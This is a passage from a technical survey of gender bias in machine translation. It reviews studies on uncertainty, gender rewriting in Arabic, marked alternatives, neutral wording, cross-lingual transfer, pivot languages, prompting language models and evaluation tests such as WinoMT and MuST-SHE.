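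Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, tested whether models are more uncertain when they should be. They used WinoMT sentences with "he", "she" and "they", and drew 128 random translations of each from the model. Because gender can appear on any word that agrees, their main measure compares whole translations. The surprisal of a translation y is

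I(y) = −log(average similarity of y to the sampled translations)

and the entropy is the average surprisal. In one Russian example, the word for "courier" was masculine in every sample, but the verb "thanked" was sometimes feminine. A measure based on the noun alone gave zero, while the whole-sentence measure gave 0.65.

The results for the translation system OPUS-MT were:

| Average entropy | Gender stated | Gender not stated |
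|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| French | 1.79 | 1.43 |
| Ukrainian | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| Russian | 1.56 | 1.68 |

An unbiased model should be more uncertain when the sentence doesn't state the gender. The Spanish and French models were less uncertain, even though they translated better overall than the other two. A second system, M2M100, showed the same pattern. (The measure also picks up differences in wording that have nothing to do with gender, so small gaps don't mean much.)

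OPUS-MT seems to follow the gender stereotype when no pronoun conflicts with it. When it translated "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair" into Spanish, 43 of the 128 samples had a female mechanic. The pronoun favoured the feminine form and the stereotype favoured the masculine, so the model gave both forms substantial probability. With "they" instead of "she", it produced only male mechanics in all four languages. If the feminine form had even a 5% probability, 128 samples would all be masculine only about once in 700 attempts.

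The researchers also tested a version of OPUS-MT with the gender component removed from its vectors for professions. In Ukrainian, the mechanic in the "she" sentence was female in all 128 samples, up from 72. But in the "they" sentence, the samples went from all masculine to all feminine, though the source sentence did not justify either.

### Asking the user

A translation app can ask for the speaker's and listener's genders, but it then needs a way to apply the answers. The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus, by Alhafni and colleagues, provides examples to learn from. The corpus began with 63,240 pairs of English and Arabic subtitles. Professional linguists labelled the gender of the speaker and the listener in each Arabic sentence, and rewrote the gendered sentences for the other possible combinations of genders. After they discarded faulty sentences, 58,035 originals remained, and the rewritten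 versions brought the total to 80,326.

Each sentence has a version for each of the four combinations of speaker and listener gender. The linguists could change or replace words but not add or remove any, so a script could find the gendered words by comparing the versions position by position. Gendered words make up 9.7% of all words. In about 97% of cases, the rewritten word was another form of the same lemma, and in the rest it was a different word, such as "mom" for "dad". Under the guidelines, the linguists could not assume, for example, that a speaker who says "You are my husband" is a woman.

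Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2022), in *User-Centric Gender Rewriting*, used the corpus to build a program that takes an Arabic sentence and a requested combination of genders. It works in three steps:

1. **Identify gender.** A language model labels each word and any pronoun attached to it separately, because the two can refer to different people.
2. **Rewrite the words that conflict with the request.** The program looks each one up in the training corpus. If the word isn't there, a morphological generator produces the other form, and if that fails, a neural network spells it out letter by letter.
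3. **Choose a sentence.** If there are several candidates, a language model picks the most probable one.

The researchers compared the program's changes with the linguists', using F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

| Development set | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neural network for the whole task | 79.0 | 79.8 | 79.1 |
| Three steps, corpus lookup only | 88.2 | 71.2 | 84.2 |
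| With the morphological generator | 88.6 | 85.8 | 88.0 |
| With the neural network as well | 88.5 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| With 800,000 more training sentences | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.3 |

The complete program scored 88.42 on the final test set. The morphological generator, which needs no training data, added almost four points on the development set. The 800,000 extra sentences that the program itself had rewritten added only 0.2, although they were about 14 times as many as the original training set contained.

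The program made mistakes in 5.5% of its outputs. Errors were more common when the listener was a woman. Out of 6,647 sentences for each pairing, 480 were faulty when a man spoke to a woman and 268 when a man spoke to a man. Two thirds of the errors came from the first step.

The program can also correct another system's translations. Google Translate's Arabic output had a BLEU score of 13.59 against the reference translations for two men and 10.96 against those for two women. After the program rewrote this output, the scores were 13.71 and 13.23, so the gap fell from 2.63 points to 0.48 without retraining Google Translate.

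A system that asks users about gender might annoy them if it asked constantly. In the corpus's original subtitles, the listener's gender affected about 31% of the Arabic sentences and the speaker's about 6%, which gives a rough idea of how often a system would need to ask. An app could store the speaker's answer and ask about the listener only when the translation depended on it. The shares are probably lower across all subtitles, because the researchers selected sentences with "I" or "you", which appear in fewer than half of the subtitles in the full collection.

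A more serious limitation is that the corpus covers only speakers and listeners. It does not help with sentences about other people, such as "The nurse helped the doctor", and someone translating a news article may not know the doctor's gender either. The corpus also includes only masculine and feminine forms. The researchers knew of no published research on non-binary forms in Arabic, although they mention grassroots efforts to develop them.

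### Showing the alternatives

If the user can't specify genders in advance, the system can show the possible translations. Earlier systems offered two versions of a sentence, one with everyone masculine and one with everyone feminine. For "The secretary was angry with the boss", these two versions omit the cases where one person is a woman and the other is a man. Listing every combination separately takes 2ᵏ translations for k people, which soon becomes impractical.

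Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, avoid this by producing one translation and marking only the phrases that change:

{El secretario / La secretaria} estaba {enojado / enojada} con {el jefe / la jefa}

The system also links each marked phrase to a person in the English sentence. Without these links, the three phrases would allow 2³ = 8 combinations, including the ungrammatical *El secretario estaba enojada*. The first two phrases are linked to the secretary, so they change together, which leaves the four correct versions. A sentence about ten people would still need only one marked translation.

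To learn the links, the model has an extra term in its training loss:

L = L_translation − (λ/n) Σᵢ log Pᵢ

Here n is the number of marked phrases, and Pᵢ is the attention weight between the i-th phrase and the English word for the person it describes. The term rewards the model for attending to the right person, and λ sets how much this matters compared with the translation itself.

Ordinary parallel corpora don't contain such markings. The researchers released about 50,000 marked sentence pairs for each of five target languages, and used them to build a pipeline that adds markings to ordinary training data:

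1. A language model finds the people in the English sentence whose gender is unstated.
2. A translation model rewrites the existing translation with all of these people masculine, and again with all of them feminine. Lattice rescoring, the method that Saunders and Byrne used, ensures that only gendered forms change.
3. A program merges the two versions and marks the places where they differ.
4. Another model links each marked phrase to a person.

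The table compares a system trained on the small marked set with one trained on a full corpus processed by the pipeline. Recall is the share of ambiguous sentences for which the system offered alternatives. The BLEU gap is the difference in score between masculine and feminine versions.

| | Recall, small set | Recall, full corpus | BLEU gap, ordinary system | BLEU gap, full corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
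| German | 71.5% | 87.5% | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| Spanish | 77.3% | 92.0% | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| French | 67.8% | 86.7% | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Portuguese | 82.6% | 94.4% | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Russian | 54.5% | 77.2% | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Italian | – | 89.4% | 11.6 | 3.2 |

The system rarely offered alternatives unnecessarily, with a precision between 81% and 94%, and general translation quality fell by at most 0.7 BLEU. The Italian result is encouraging because the researchers had no marked Italian data, so the models had to apply what they learned from the other languages. But Italian is closely related to three of those languages, and the pipeline relied on lists of Italian word forms.

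The marked phrases were less reliable, with only 38% to 62% matching the human annotations. Much of the mismatch may come from different vocabulary, because 79% to 88% of the phrases matched when the pipeline started from a human translation.

The format would need changes for a language like Amharic. Each marked phrase has two forms and is linked to one person. But the Amharic verb in "The nurse helped the doctor" normally depends on the gender of both people, so it would need four forms and a link to each person.

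Offering alternatives also works only if a reader is willing to choose between them. Many translations go straight onto a web page or into another program, so the system has to output a single version. When Garg and colleagues measured general translation quality, they kept the more probable form of each marked phrase. That rule is sensible for an evaluation, but in everyday use it would restore the default that the alternatives were meant to avoid.

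### Neutral wording

A neutral translation doesn't require anyone to choose a gender for the person, and it can include people who are neither men nor women. In English, changing one word is often enough, such as "spokesman" to "spokesperson". In a language with gender agreement, the translator has to remove every sign of the person's gender, including those on articles, adjectives and verbs.

One technique is to use a noun whose gender stays the same whoever it refers to. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, give several translations of a sentence that begins "Pensioners are in favour of…":

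| | Usual wording | Neutral wording | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | *i pensionati* | *le persone pensionate* | pensioned people |
| German | *die Rentner* | *die Menschen in Rente* | people in retirement |
| Greek | *oi syntaxioúchoi* | *ta syntaxiodotiména átoma* | the retired individuals |
| Spanish | *los pensionistas* | *hay pensionistas que…* | there are pensioners who… |

The Italian *pensionate* is feminine only because it agrees with *persone* ("people"), a feminine noun that covers both men and women. The Spanish version only needs to drop the article, because *pensionistas* has the same form for both genders.

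One test set contains 1,500 European Parliament sentences for each language, half of which do not specify people's gender. In that half, the original translations mostly used masculine forms for mixed or unspecified groups. A system trained on such professional translations therefore learns to use the masculine by default.

Professional translators wrote the neutral versions. When three of them worked on the same sentences, their neutral phrases were identical in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. This makes training data harder to design, because a model trained on one neutral version of each sentence is penalised for producing another that is just as good.

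Savoldi and colleagues then prompted five openly available language models to label each English sentence as gendered or neutral and translate it accordingly. The models labelled most sentences correctly but often gave gendered translations of sentences they had labelled neutral. Greek and Italian had the fewest correct neutral translations. Results were better with larger models and with prompts that included detailed guidelines.

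An analysis of the best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, found that it hardly used the English sentence when assigning the neutral label. It seems to have checked for words like "he" or "her" and chosen "neutral" when there were none. That is a reasonable way to detect ambiguity, but it doesn't help with rephrasing a Greek sentence.

### Greek, Dutch and the word "their"

*GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) tested how DeepL, Google Translate and two language models, GPT-4o and EuroLLM, translate 510 English sentences into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch when given no instructions about gender. The sentences, such as "The assistant finished the work", do not state the person's gender.

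On average, the systems used masculine forms in 74% of the Spanish translations, 72% of the Greek and 67% of the German. None of the Greek translations was neutral. Most of the Dutch ones were, because most Dutch job titles have a single form for all genders.

Changing "the work" to "their work" made the results worse. In Greek, at most 3% of any system's translations became neutral, and 43% of Google Translate's translations contained errors. In Dutch, the systems often translated "their" as "his" or "her", adding a gender that was absent from the original translation.

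The researchers also asked GPT-4o for every possible gender alternative for 30 of the sentences. Neutral versions made up 16% of the alternatives in German and 54% in Dutch. In Greek, 47% were masculine, 50% were feminine, and only one or two of about 70 were neutral or inclusive. Neutral Greek is possible, since Savoldi and colleagues' translators wrote 1,500 sentences of it. The tests date from early 2025, so current models may do better, but results may be worse for Tigrinya and Sidama, which have far less text than Greek.

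*Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025), a larger comparison, found that systems also fail to use neutral words that are readily available. It examined 21 systems translating adjectives into Icelandic, Czech and Spanish. Many Spanish adjectives have one form for both genders, such as *arrogante* ("arrogant"), and a translator can also rephrase, for example by writing *en forma* ("in shape") for "fit". Icelandic and Czech adjectives have a neuter form, although people don't normally use it for a person.

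When "I" or "you" did not indicate the person's gender, no system's share of neutral translations changed by more than three percentage points. Most systems produced a larger share of masculine translations. For example, the feminine share of Llama 3 70B's Czech translations fell from 35% to 3%. A few systems produced a larger share of feminine translations, including one Czech system whose feminine share rose from 43% to 60%.

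The pronoun "they" produced a neutral response in only five cases across all systems and languages. The largest increase was in Claude 3.5's Icelandic translations, where the neutral share rose from 22% to 40%. But the model did this mainly by writing both endings, as in *huglítil(l)* ("timid"), which still offers only a masculine and a feminine form.

*Translate With Care* tests translation from six genderless languages into English with 3,950 cases. The systems struggled to stay neutral even though a neutral English translation often needs only "they", which suggests that gender agreement isn't the only obstacle.

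### Is neutral wording worth the cost?

Neutral wording sometimes sounds clumsy or slightly changes the meaning. Dawkins and colleagues accept that forcing neutrality can make a translation less coherent and less faithful. The usual response is to use neutral wording only when the source does not state the person's gender. Savoldi and colleagues designed their task this way, partly because neutral versions of sentences with a stated gender can be wordy and unnecessary.

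A drawback of that reply is that if systems use neutral wording only for people whose gender is ambiguous and those whose pronoun is "they", non-binary people will regularly receive the less natural translations. Using neutral adjectives for everyone, where the language has good ones, would avoid this difference but change many more sentences.

Gender-neutral grammar doesn't prevent stereotyped translations. Dawkins and colleagues found that systems translated "thick" as "dumb" in stereotypically masculine contexts and "fat" in stereotypically feminine ones, although both translations can be grammatically neutral.

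Speakers of smaller languages may also have few established neutral forms, and a training set can't determine which new ones people will accept. Amharic's respectful verb forms are a partial solution, but noun endings would often still show the person's gender, and using the respectful forms would change the tone. Amharic speakers would have to decide whether such sentences sound right before anyone could write training examples.

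## Borrowing from larger languages and from large language models

Most of the remedies discussed so far need people who can write, swap or check sentences in the target language. A project with few speakers and few tools might instead try to reuse work done for larger languages. It could train one model on many languages, so that training on German also affects the model's Amharic. It could also translate between two small languages through English, or give a general-purpose language model an instruction about a person's gender.

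### One model for many languages

A multilingual translation model usually has one encoder and one decoder for all its languages. If training on German teaches the encoder to connect "she" with "the mechanic", the model can also use that connection when translating into Amharic. It still has to learn the Amharic feminine endings from Amharic text.

Lee, Koh and colleagues (2023), in *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation*, measured how much carries over. They fine-tuned a compact multilingual model, SMaLL-100, on English–German data alone and then ran WinoMT in German and nine other languages:

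| WinoMT accuracy | German | Nine other languages | Gain elsewhere as a share of the German gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.4% | 45.0% | – |
| 172,862 balanced sentence pairs | 72.9% | 49.7% | 30% |
| Saunders and Byrne's 388 sentences | 78.0% | 52.7% | 37% |
| Balanced pairs and an extra training loss | 84.7% | 65.5% | 75% |

Changing only the data passed on about a third of the improvement. The extra loss, which more than doubled that share, acts on the encoder. For each English sentence i, with an average encoder vector hᵢ, it is

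Lᵢ = −Σ log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, h⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(hᵢ, h*)/τ) ]

Here h⁺ is the vectors of sentences with the same gender as sentence i, h* is those of both genders, sim is the cosine between two vectors, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates them. The loss falls as sentences about women move closer to each other and further from sentences about men. Computing the loss does not require gendered words in the target language. When the researchers trained on English–Turkish pairs instead, accuracy still rose in every language they tested, even though Turkish has no grammatical gender. It was on average 3.6 points lower than with German.

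The benefit varied by language. Accuracy rose by 32 points in Spanish, 14 in Ukrainian and 11 in Russian. On MT-GenEval, Hindi gained the least of eight languages, rising from 52.7% to 59.0%, and accuracy in Hindi remained 31 points higher for men than for women.

Some of the gain probably comes from copying the pronoun's gender onto everyone in the sentence, as in Naik and colleagues' fine-tuned systems. Lee and colleagues also scored the other person in each WinoMT sentence. The English doesn't state that person's gender, so the score can only measure agreement with the pronoun. It rose from 48.6% to 72.7%, above the 67.4% for the person the pronoun refers to. A loss that uses one average vector for the whole sentence would be expected to have this effect.

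The researchers checked general translation quality in 20 languages, including Amharic, and found that the average BLEU score fell slightly, from 16.1 to 15.8. They had no gender test for Amharic, so it is unknown whether any of the improvement carried over to that language.

Sharing a model between languages can also do harm. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) compared two designs trained on the same data in four language pairs. A fully shared encoder and decoder showed more gender bias than separate ones for each language, and its vectors for the source words contained less information about gender. A small language rarely has enough text to train its own encoder and decoder.

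Results for language models that write text rather than translate it are also mixed. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, fine-tuned models on English data intended to reduce stereotypes and toxic language, then tested them in other languages. The improvement carried over less to languages with less training data, and the models' text often became less fluent. In one case, a model fine-tuned on English stopped answering a German prompt in German.

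Stereotypes also differ between languages. *Dual Debiasing* points out that in many Slavic and Baltic languages "doctor" has a weaker association with men than in English, or even an association with women, because more doctors are women where those languages are spoken. Training data that corrects an English stereotype could overcorrect a model's associations in such a language, or correct a bias that doesn't exist in it.

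### Easier transfer into English

The most successful case of transfer is in translation into English, although most of the trouble occurs in translation out of English. In *Translate With Care*, systems translate into English from six genderless languages with low to medium resources (Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani), and the only gender choice they mostly have to make is which pronoun to use.

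Of its 3,950 cases, 1,567 contain a clue that determines the answer. In an Indonesian example, Isabella loves sports, Ali loves music, and *dia* ("he" or "she") wants to be a professional athlete, so the pronoun should be "she". A further 1,593 cases have no such clue but could prompt a stereotyped answer, and the remaining 790 are neutral.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 89% of the cases with a clue right but only 36% of all cases. Where a stereotype could influence the choice, it wrote "he" 60% of the time and "she" 22%. The ratio of masculine to feminine was 4.3 to 1 for sentences about leadership and 1.5 to 1 for sentences about stereotypically feminine traits.

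The fine-tuned mBART-50, a much smaller model, scored 87.6% on the test set, while GPT-4 scored 35.4%. When fine-tuned on Indonesian alone, mBART-50 still scored 78.3% across all six languages. But the comparison overstates the difference between the models, because only the fine-tuned model had seen the dataset's convention for neutral answers. The expected answer was "one", as in "Sally and Adam are rivals. One runs faster," and "they" apparently didn't count. GPT-4 used "they" in about 13% of the cases open to stereotypes.

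Transfer was probably easy here because the model translated every source language into English. Once it had learned to write "one" when translating from Indonesian, it could use the same word when translating from Estonian. Training on Spanish doesn't teach a model the Amharic word for a female judge in the same way.

### Gender lost on the way through English

Parallel corpora for two small languages are rare, so systems often translate the first language into English and the English into the second. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives an example from Google's system of the time. A woman says "I am happy" in Bulgarian, and the French translation uses the masculine *heureux*. The author suspects that the system went through English:

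| | A woman speaking | A man speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | *Shtastliva săm* | *Shtastliv săm* |
| English | I am happy | I am happy |
| Correct French | *Je suis heureuse* | *Je suis heureux* |

The Bulgarian adjective shows the speaker's gender and the English one doesn't, so the second step starts from an ambiguous source, although the original sentence was clear.

Translation into English keeps the gender of a single person referred to as "he" or "she", but usually loses the gender of speakers, listeners and groups. Arabic *mumarriḍāt* ("female nurses") becomes "nurses", and Tigrinya *metsiʾen* ("they came", about women) becomes "they came". Translating from Tigrinya into Amharic through English can therefore lose the listener's gender, even though Tigrinya and Amharic both mark it on the verb.

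Cabrera and Niehues (2023), in *Gender Lost In Translation*, measured the loss between French and Italian. They trained small systems on TED talks, with between about 100,000 and 270,000 sentences for each direction, and left out all direct French–Italian data. Then they tested sentences in which the source always showed the person's gender. For words that agree with the speaker, the share of correct forms was:

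| Route | Feminine | Masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Through English | 19.2% | 48.7% |
| Through German | 18.4% | 49.8% |
| Through Spanish | 29.4% | 45.7% |
| Direct, trained on pairs with English | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| Direct, trained on pairs with Spanish | 23.8% | 50.6% |

(The scores are low for men too because a synonym of the expected word counts as a failure.)

The feminine score was 61% below the masculine one with English as the bridge language, and 36% below with Spanish, which marks the speaker's gender on adjectives as French and Italian do. German has grammatical gender but was no better than English, probably because its adjectives don't change after "I am" or "I felt", so *ich bin glücklich* ("I am happy") can be said by a man or a woman. A useful bridge language has to mark gender on the same words as the source and target languages do.

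Translating directly, without an English sentence in between, hardly helped either. The feminine score was just one point higher, and the model had still learned French and Italian only through pairs with English. When the sentence described someone other than the speaker, as in "my dad felt alienated", the English normally kept the gender clue, and the feminine score for translation through English was 39.8%.

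The test contained only 64 sentences with a female speaker and 56 with a male one, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Both languages have far more resources than Tigrinya or Amharic. But the loss in the English step comes from English grammar, so it should affect any pair of languages that mark the speaker's gender.

A bridge system could avoid some of the loss by attaching a note to the English sentence, such as "the speaker is a woman". Reading the gender from the source would require an analyser or a model that can process the language, and the system translating out of English would have to follow the note.

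### Stating the gender in the prompt

Language models can accept such notes in ordinary words. Early results were poor when the prompt simply asked for a translation. *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, by Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan (2023), reported both problems for Bengali and five other low-resource languages. *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) proposed using the prompt to control gender, by requesting either one gender or both versions.

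In *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested a two-step method. In their example, a model might translate "The carpenter built the attendant a desk as a gesture of her love" into German with a male carpenter, *der Schreiner*.

1. A language model reads the English and compares how probable "male" and "female" are as descriptions of the carpenter. It chooses the more probable one.
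2. The translation prompt includes the answer, either as a label, "carpenter (female)", or as an instruction, "Use the feminine form for 'carpenter'". A program removes any leftover label from the translation.

In the first step, Llama 3.3 70B identified the gender correctly in 99.3% of cases. The model may have seen some of the test sentences in training, since the test has been public since 2018. Even so, this step seems close to solved for short English sentences.

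The evidence on the second step is weaker. The researchers tested five models on German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Adding the label raised COMET, the automatic quality score, in 18 of 20 combinations of model and language, but never by more than 1.3 points. Deliberately wrong labels lowered the score in all 20, so the labels did affect the translations. But COMET measures general quality, and the main results don't include a count of gender errors. When the language model Llama 3.3 70B judged the translations, those made with gender information won 18 to 40 percentage points more often than they lost, but the same model had also supplied the genders.

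Instructions to avoid gender are harder to follow. In *Did I (she) or I (he) buy this?*, Popović, Lapshinova-Koltunski and Göldner (2025) prompted three language models to translate Amazon reviews into two Slavic languages, using gender-neutral forms for the reviewer. The prompt reduced the bias but also caused errors.

These prompt tests cover only European target languages, and a label such as "nurse (female)" doesn't supply the Amharic noun ending or verb form. Models can also lose the ability to follow such instructions. Scholz and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on translations largely removed it in Spanish.

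### Correcting Ukrainian translations

Ukrainian is a better test because it has rich gender agreement and a moderate amount of data. Ivanovs and colleagues mostly failed when they fine-tuned with gender labels, but had more success using a language model to edit finished translations.

They put 81 occupations into ten English templates, which gave 810 sentences. Two templates were about Anne, two were about Tom, and six didn't state a gender. The translation models mBART and OPUS-MT translated all of them. Then Lapa, an open model that Ukrainian developers adapted from Google's Gemma 3, received each translation with an instruction to put the occupation into a specified gender and keep the sentence's structure. Two Ukrainian speakers labelled the gender of every result. Combining the templates for each person gives:

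| Correct gender | Anne, before → after | Tom, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| mBART | 50.0% → 76.5% | 93.8% → 96.9% |
| OPUS-MT | 25.3% → 68.5% | 91.4% → 94.4% |

The correction more than halved the difference between Anne and Tom in both systems. Accuracy for women in stereotypically male occupations rose from 30.0% to 62.9% for mBART and from 10.0% to 52.9% for OPUS-MT, but they remained the hardest case.

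The published overall accuracies after correction, 86.9% for mBART and 84.6% for OPUS-MT, are higher because they again include the neutral sentences and count masculine translations of them as correct. The paper compares these figures with Microsoft Translator's 41.3% for Ukrainian on WinoMT in 2019, but the comparison is of little use because nearly every WinoMT sentence states a gender.

Even the figures for Anne overstate success, because the annotators labelled a sentence feminine if it had any feminine word describing the person. Their guidelines give the example *Anna ye dosvidchenoyu naukovtsem* ("Anna is an experienced scientist"), which has a feminine adjective and a masculine noun. Lapa produced some half-corrected sentences like this, and they count as successes.

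The paper also reports that the share of feminine translations rose from 15.4% to 22.9%, close to the 20% of sentences that mention Anne. This match is partly a coincidence. After correction, an average of 72.5% of the sentences about Anne had feminine translations, which accounts for only 14.5 of the 22.9 percentage points. More than a third of the feminine translations therefore described Tom or someone whose gender the English didn't state.

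Lapa didn't have to infer anyone's gender because the prompt specified it. With a step like the one Tran and colleagues used on the English, the method could run without a person labelling each sentence. The method also depended on a language model already adapted to Ukrainian. In an earlier English–Spanish experiment that Ivanovs and colleagues cite, a larger model, GPT-4, produced a similar outcome, fixing 80% of the gender problems but making unnecessary changes elsewhere.

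The Ukrainian study also shows a risk of borrowing from a related language. OPUS-MT sometimes produced Russian output. The researchers suggest that its training data contained Russian text, or that its developers started from a Russian model to make up for the shortage of Ukrainian data. They object to treating Russian as a convenient substitute, given the long history of political suppression of Ukrainian.

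### Does better translation reduce gender errors?

If gender errors disappeared as translation improved, small languages could simply wait for better models. Lee and colleagues compared seven versions of three multilingual models and found that average WinoMT accuracy rose almost in step with BLEU, with a correlation of 0.98. Three of the models show the pattern:

| Average of ten languages | BLEU | Accuracy | Accuracy for men minus women | Stereotypical minus anti-stereotypical |
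|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL-100 | 32.0 | 46.3% | 31.4 | 9.9 |
| M2M-100 | 34.6 | 49.7% | 26.9 | 18.1 |
| NLLB-200 | 40.9 | 62.4% | 9.4 | 24.9 |

Better models were more accurate and treated men and women more equally, but they relied more on stereotypes. As in the earlier example of nurses and mechanics, feminine forms seem to improve first where they match the stereotype.

A system can also translate better overall but be less accurate on gender. A 2023 version of ChatGPT had a lower BLEU score than M2M-100 but got more people's gender right (54.3%). In Manna and colleagues' tests, instruction training improved gender accuracy for women far more than additional parallel text did. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) found that Seamless, a large multilingual speech model, retained almost no information about the speaker's gender. Its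 feminine accuracy was at most 17.6%, compared with an average of 78.5% for the best system in the study.

It is hard to find published tests of recent models translating into the languages with the least data, such as Amharic, Tigrinya, Marathi and Maltese, or new tests for Hindi. Sewunetie and colleagues collected their Amharic examples from Google Translate in January 2024. Researchers are still building tests for smaller languages, including those for Basque in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), but results for Basque don't show whether a model can make an Amharic verb agree with two people.

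Current models are much stronger than the ones in these experiments and probably make fewer gender errors in Amharic. But if they follow the pattern in the table, the remaining errors will be more common for female engineers and male nurses, and a single accuracy figure could hide that.

### When translations become training data

People publish machine translations on the web, and developers collect web text to train the next model. *ConGA* warns that biased translations could re-enter training this way and increase the imbalance, though it doesn't measure the effect. The risk should be greatest for small languages, because Thompson and colleagues' web survey suggests that machine translation already makes up much of their available text.

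A simple calculation shows how the imbalance could grow. Suppose people write the masculine form for 60% of the doctors whose gender the English doesn't state, and a translation system always writes the most probable form, which is masculine. If machine translations make up a share s of the next corpus, its masculine share is

0.6 × (1 − s) + 1 × s

| Machine-translated share | Masculine forms | Chance that five uses include no feminine form |
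|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 8% |
| 50% | 80% | 33% |
| 80% | 92% | 66% |

The last column uses the earlier formula for missing forms. Most of the damage in a small corpus could come from here.

The increase comes from the system always choosing the most probable form. If it drew forms at random in proportion to their probabilities, the masculine share would stay at about 60%. The imbalance also stops growing if the machine-translated share of the corpus stays constant. If that share stays at half, the next system would again always choose the masculine form, and the masculine share would remain at 80%.

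Errors on clear sources can also re-enter training, as they did in Saunders and Byrne's machine-translated data. Adding human translations lowers the share of faulty pairs but doesn't remove them, so a developer has to find and correct or discard them.

The same process can also spread feminine forms if someone controls the gender of the output. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* used GPT-4 to write a masculine and a feminine version of two million utterances for training. For a small language, it is difficult to find a model that writes the feminine versions correctly and enough speakers to check them before they are added to the corpus.

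## How gender errors are measured and what the tests miss

Testing a system for a low-resource language takes the same scarce speakers and tools as building it. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Scholz and colleagues had a gender test for Amharic, so their training could have helped or harmed Amharic translations without anyone noticing. Even where a test exists, a single overall score can hide harm to one gender, as it did for women in the Ukrainian fine-tuning.

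### One noun per sentence

WinoMT's scoring checks the gender of one noun, such as "engineer", and ignores the rest of the translation. If the English is about a woman, all of these would pass:

- Spanish *La ingeniera alemán es muy experto* ("The German engineer is very skilled"), with two masculine adjectives
- Hebrew *ha-mehandeset katav* ("the engineer wrote"), with a masculine verb
- the French sentence from Naik and colleagues' system, with a female driver followed by *il* ("he").

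Identifying the noun's gender can also go wrong, even in the eight languages that Stanovsky and colleagues chose because accurate tools existed for them. For Arabic, they counted any noun with the letter *ta marbuta*, the usual spelling of the feminine ending *-a*, as feminine. That works for most job titles but would mislabel the masculine noun *khalīfa* ("caliph"). In Hebrew, the masculine and feminine words for "baker" are spelled the same without vowel marks, so no program can tell them apart by spelling alone.

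Amharic would be even harder to score. In a sentence about "a doctor" rather than "the doctor", the noun has no gendered ending, so the scoring program would have to determine gender from the verb, which HornMorpho can analyze in several ways.

WinoMT scores also depend on details that have little to do with whether a system follows the pronoun. When Stanovsky and colleagues added "pretty" before the women in the test and "handsome" before the men, Google Translate's accuracy rose by 10.4 points in Spanish, 11.2 in Russian and 4.5 in Ukrainian. *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021) found that putting any adjective before an occupation led to more feminine translations, even if the adjective was stereotypically masculine. WinoMT's original sentences mostly name occupations without adjectives, so they may produce more masculine translations than text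 that describes people.

### Scoring every gendered word

In *Gender in Danger?*, Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) built MuST-SHE, a test made of sentences spoken in TED talks and their human translations, 1,062 into Italian and 1,074 into French. A Spanish part was added later. About half of the sentences require feminine forms and half masculine ones. In some, the correct form depends on the speaker's gender, which the English text doesn't show. In the others, a word such as "she" or "mom" indicates the gender.

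A linguist marked every gendered word in the translations and added a version with the opposite gender:

- *Sono **nata** e **cresciuta** a Mumbai* ("I was born and brought up in Mumbai", said by a woman)
- *Sono **nato** e **cresciuto** a Mumbai* (the wrong version)

A program then searches the system's output for each marked word in either form. Later studies with this corpus report two numbers:

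coverage = (correct forms + wrong forms) / marked words

accuracy = correct forms / (correct forms + wrong forms)

This method needs no morphological analyser, because the linguist has already supplied both forms. It also detects errors that BLEU can't. When Bentivogli and colleagues gave an English–Italian speech translation system a label with the speaker's gender, BLEU fell from 24.1 to 23.8. But the published shares of correct and wrong forms imply that gender accuracy rose from 70% to 82%, with coverage steady at just over 58%.

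The program can't score a word the system has paraphrased. *Under the Morphosyntactic Lens* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2022) reports that between 28% and 47% of the marked words appeared in the output in neither their masculine nor their feminine form. Linguists read more than 5,000 of these cases and found much the same bias as the automatic scores had shown. They also found many neutral rewordings. For "I felt really good", the expected French *Je me suis senti* shows the speaker's gender in writing, but one system wrote *Je me sentais*, which doesn't. This may be the best possible translation of an ambiguous source, but it doesn't count toward the system's score.

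A German version of MuST-SHE shows how much an average can conceal. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *Test Suites Task*, used 200 sentences to test 11 systems, whose overall accuracy was between 74% and 80%. The ranges for different kinds of sentence were:

| | Feminine forms | Masculine forms |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence contains a gender clue | 81–87% | 75–81% |
| The sentence is about the speaker, with no clue | 11–50% | 84–100% |

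When the English text stated the gender, the systems did about equally well for women and men. When it didn't, they mostly wrote masculine forms, which were right whenever the speaker was a man. Only 23 sentences were about a female speaker, so each system's score is imprecise. GPT-4's 10.5%, for example, probably means 2 words out of 19. But all 11 systems favored masculine forms.

### Do occupations stand for the rest?

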